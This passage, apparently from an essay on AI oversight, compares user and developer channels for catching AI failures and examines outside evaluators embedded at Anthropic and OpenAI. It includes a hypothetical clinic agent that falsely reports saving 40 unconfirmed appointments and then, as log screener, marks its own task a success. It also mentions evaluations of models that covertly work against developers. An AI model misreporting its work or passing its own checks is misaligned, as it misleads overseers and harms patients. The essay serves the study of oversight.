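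A wider reporting duty could require a small software company to report under several laws. If the hospital, the software company and the model's developer each reported the cancelled appointments, officials could count one incident three times. Matias and Zhang propose common standards for incident reports, cheaper ways to submit them, and rules on conflicts of interest, since the companies that know most about an incident often have reasons to play it down. A shared incident number would also help, because each organisation could add its evidence to the same record.

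Even if a reporting law covered the whole supply chain, someone who deliberately released an AI-powered worm would not report it. The people whose computers it infected could, but many would not know that an AI model was involved.

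## Whether the user and developer channels check each other

The developer of the model behind an AI-powered worm may never hear of it, while the owner of an infected computer may at least notice strange behaviour. If each side often notices what the other misses, two oversight channels are worth much more than one. The argument for keeping both rests on three premises:

1. Users and developers miss different failures.
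2. Their misses do not share a cause.
3. A report from one side can bring about a fix without the other side's goodwill.

### Why the overlap matters

Suppose developers catch 60% of a system's failures and users catch 20%. The share that at least one of them catches is

caught by either = 60% + 20% − caught by both

| How the catches overlap | Caught by both | Caught by either |
|---|---|---|
| Users find only what developers already found | 20% | 60% |
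| The two are independent | 12% | 68% |
| The two never overlap | 0% | 80% |

The users' 20% therefore adds between 0 and 20 percentage points. Even assuming independence is optimistic, because some failures are easier for everyone to notice. Suppose half of the failures are easy and half are hard. Developers catch 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, while users catch 35% and 5%. The averages are still 60% and 20%, but developers and users together catch only 63.5%, even if they work independently within each half.

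A developer could estimate the total number of failures by checking how many of its known failures users also reported. Biologists use a similar method to estimate how many fish live in a lake, marking the fish from one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next. If the developer found 600 failures, users found 200, and 120 were on both lists, the estimated total is 600 × 200 ÷ 120 = 1,000.

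This estimate is reliable only if the two lists are independent. Blind spots that the channels share increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate and makes the developer's list look more complete. If the true total is 1,000 but shared blind spots raise the overlap to 180, the estimate falls to 667. The two lists contain 620 different failures, so the developer will think it has missed 47 when it has missed 380.

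### Do they miss different failures?

The user and developer channels often check each other. The captioning team tested its system for bias for months without noticing that it called mosques churches, and some of Claude's users noticed its decline in August 2025 before Anthropic did. Developers sometimes find the problem first. Before Shumer lost his files, OpenAI knew from replayed coding sessions that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes deleted the wrong things.

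This difference is shrinking for failures that appear in an agent's detailed traces, such as failed commands and false claims about tests. A developer with a good enough AI reviewer can increasingly find everything in those traces that a user could find. But the traces often don't record what the user wanted or what happened later, and a better reviewer can't recover that missing information from them.

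Users and developers can't always check each other, because they sometimes miss the same failure. Many users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and OpenAI's release tests did not measure sycophancy. Expert testers, who assessed the model differently, had noticed something odd. Their assessment was more useful here than more user ratings or more of the same tests would have been.

### Causes that both channels share

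The developer designs most of what a user sees. Suppose its engineers wrongly believe that their agent moves deleted files to a recycle bin. They say so on the help page, so users don't worry when the agent deletes something. The engineers also write no test for permanent loss, because they think it cannot happen. Users and developers have different evidence, but neither group checks whether deleted files can be recovered, because both hold the same false belief.

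Most reports also end up with the developer. Suppose everyone reports the failures they notice, and the developer's staff fix half of those reported. With the figures above, 34% of all failures are fixed if the channels are independent and 40% if they never overlap. Even if users and developers together noticed every failure, only 50% would be fixed. A company in this position should improve its triage before it buys another detection tool.

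A newer shared cause is the AI model itself, which may both explain a failure to the user and search the developer's logs for failures. This is plausible because Claude Opus 4.6 graded some of its own answers when Potts and Sudhof tested newer models.

### One model with one blind spot

Suppose a clinic's agent enters appointments into a database that keeps new entries only if the agent sends a second instruction to confirm them. The model behind the agent does everything else well but treats the first instruction as enough. The same model writes the report for the receptionist and screens the developer's logs.

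One afternoon the agent enters 40 appointments without confirming them, then reports that it has saved them all. When the receptionist asks whether it is sure, the model checks its commands and answers yes. That night the same model screens the log, finds 40 entries and no error message, and marks the task a success. The trace contains enough evidence to detect the failure, but only the model reads it, and it misses the failure both times. The clinic finds out when a patient arrives for an appointment that does not exist.

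Suppose the system produces 1,000 failures, of which 100 come from this blind spot. Users and the screener together catch 68% of the other 900, or 612. Of the 100, the screener catches none and users catch only five, because the reports reassure them. The total is 617 instead of the expected 680. A developer looking at the total would see a modest shortfall, although 95 of the 100 failures from the blind spot went unnoticed.

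If the developer used a different model as the screener and it caught 60% of these failures, the two channels together would catch 62 of the 100. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so the second model might make the same mistake. A short program that counted the appointments in the database after each task would be safer, because it doesn't depend on a model. The patient at the desk also provides a check that doesn't depend on a model, but it comes late.

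Using one model for everything is cheaper, and a clinic may prefer not to send its patients' records to another company. A developer can keep most of these advantages by having a second model check a random sample of tasks and ordinary software check the actions that matter most.

### Can a user's report force a fix?

Only the developer can change a model that runs on its own servers, so an individual user usually depends on the developer's goodwill. Allan Brooks had a valid complaint and a million words of evidence, but he was given advice about the thumbs-down button. Going to a regulator is not always enough either. For example, the Cobalt owner who correctly blamed the ignition switch in 2005 sent her letter to both GM and NHTSA.

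Regulators can make a company act when it would rather wait, as NHTSA has done by influencing recalls. California's Office of Emergency Services, however, is not required to review reports about AI from the public. FLARE-AI can send one report to several organisations, but most of them can only publicise the flaw or pass the report on.

Deployers have more power because they can block a failure's effects without the developer's help. PocketOS could have denied its agent access to the live database, and a company that runs a downloaded model can change or replace it. These measures protect only that deployer's customers, and the flaw remains for others who use the same model.

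Developers also depend on users, though less than users depend on them. They can repair a hosted model without asking anyone, but they may need a user's permission to read the conversation that shows what to repair. A hospital, for example, can refuse to share its traces. Each side can therefore slow the other down, but developers have far more power to stop a repair than users have to force one.

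### Should the effort go to developers' tools?

Microsoft's programmers were over four times more likely to fix a bug that Windows reported than one a person reported, and Mozilla fixed only 13% of non-developers' reports. Some would conclude that user reports are too poor to count as oversight, and that AI companies should spend their money on better traces, monitors and automatic capture.

The overlap calculation partly supports this view. If the channels are independent, raising the developers' share from 60% to 70% increases the total from 68% to 76%. Raising the users' share from 20% to 30% adds only half as much, bringing the total to 72%, because developers already catch most of what the extra reports would contain.

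However, the extra points may not cost the same. If better monitoring cost $10 million and a better reporting form cost $2 million (both invented figures), monitoring would add 0.8 points per million dollars and the form would add 2. The form would add even more if users mostly reported failures the monitors could not detect.

Automatic capture also depends on users to flag wrong answers that break no rule. A button that attaches the trace to a complaint therefore belongs to both channels, and companies do not have to choose between them. But capture cannot make a company act on unwelcome evidence. The developer decides what triggers a report, who reads it and whether it delays a release. OpenAI, for example, released the GPT-4o update despite its expert testers' doubts.

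### Are outsiders the only ones who will disclose?

Others draw the opposite lesson and trust only outsiders to disclose failures. A recent disagreement over how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research supports their view. The company's public risk report from August 2026 described a large speed-up but said it was below a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the estimate in the private version, which the evaluator METR could read, was less certain. The central estimate there was just below two, and a higher overall figure was described as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

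METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own threshold for an early warning. Readers of the public statement got a firmer answer than Anthropic had, although the statement was not false and Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low. This case concerns the pace of research rather than a failure, but a company could understate its doubts about a flaw in the same way.

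Companies do sometimes disclose unwelcome information. OpenAI published its findings about Sol, and Anthropic gave METR the private report that METR then used to criticise the company. Outsiders also have their own motives, since journalists want a striking story and competitors want customers. Above all, most outsiders lack the evidence, and METR could make its calculation only because Anthropic had given it access.

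### Outside evaluators with inside access

Outside evaluators have recently begun working inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some evidence about risk is too sensitive to publish, so the company wants evaluators to study it and share their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices, with access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams.

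In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced similar work with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says plainly that its own access is not comparable to that. Three of the arrangements compare as follows:

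| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can see | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from the company's models | Internal tools, much as Anthropic's risk teams do | Its findings, except material that Anthropic places in set categories of sensitive information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people for four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, though OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information |
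| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | How well OpenAI's tests detect behaviour such as deception | A few models, selected tests and many past transcripts | Results for released models only, with similar redactions |

These evaluators can look for failures that no customer will report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the break-in at Hugging Face happened well before the end of development, so a test of the finished model could not have caught it. Apollo does this kind of work and benefits if companies accept the argument, but the timing of the break-in supports it. METR's first task at OpenAI is to search the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding good results, for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed.

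Goodfire's work may well help OpenAI's researchers find flaws, but it strengthens the developer channel more than it checks that channel. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's statement that its own researchers are the main audience for the work, and compares it to contract work.

Evaluators inside a company can also pick up its blind spots. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) object that none of OpenAI's assessors can read its internal chat system and that only two groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it has not approved in advance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says employees help evaluators find what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards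 for this work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If OpenAI does not know where its worst failures are, it may give assessors the wrong evidence without meaning to hide anything. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, so readers will at least know what it could not examine.

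Personal ties could have a similar effect. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at will. METR published its disagreement with Anthropic after the essay appeared, which shows that these ties do not prevent criticism, at least of a moderate kind. The point about authority still stands. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but those examiners act for a regulator, and a bank cannot dismiss them.

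The evaluators' main power is to publish, so their influence depends heavily on what the companies may remove. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could speed up its competitors. METR had the right to reveal that it had relied on redacted evidence, and did so.

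This right is very useful because it lets readers distinguish a weakly supported conclusion from one whose support they cannot see, but they still have to trust METR's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from such opaque judgements, especially without settled methods for measuring the risk that people lose control of AI. Her objection applies even to a perfectly independent evaluator, since other researchers cannot correct an analysis whose data they have never seen.

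OpenAI's terms bar it from asking Apollo to remove something just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit, provided the delay has a limit.

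The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is harder to defend. No customer uses these models, so the public has no other way to learn about their failures. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could press the company to act, but outsiders will not be able to tell whether it did.

OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use. They may therefore find new failures without helping someone like Brooks, whose problem was that nobody acted on his report. An evaluator with access to both the support messages and the engineers' records could study that problem and measure how much the channels overlap. It could randomly sample 400 valid complaints and check how many concerned a flaw the developer already knew about. With the figures used earlier, the share would be 100% if users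 find only what developers have found, 60% if users' and developers' findings are independent, and zero if they never overlap. The margin of error would be about five percentage points, and the evaluator could publish the result without revealing any conversations.
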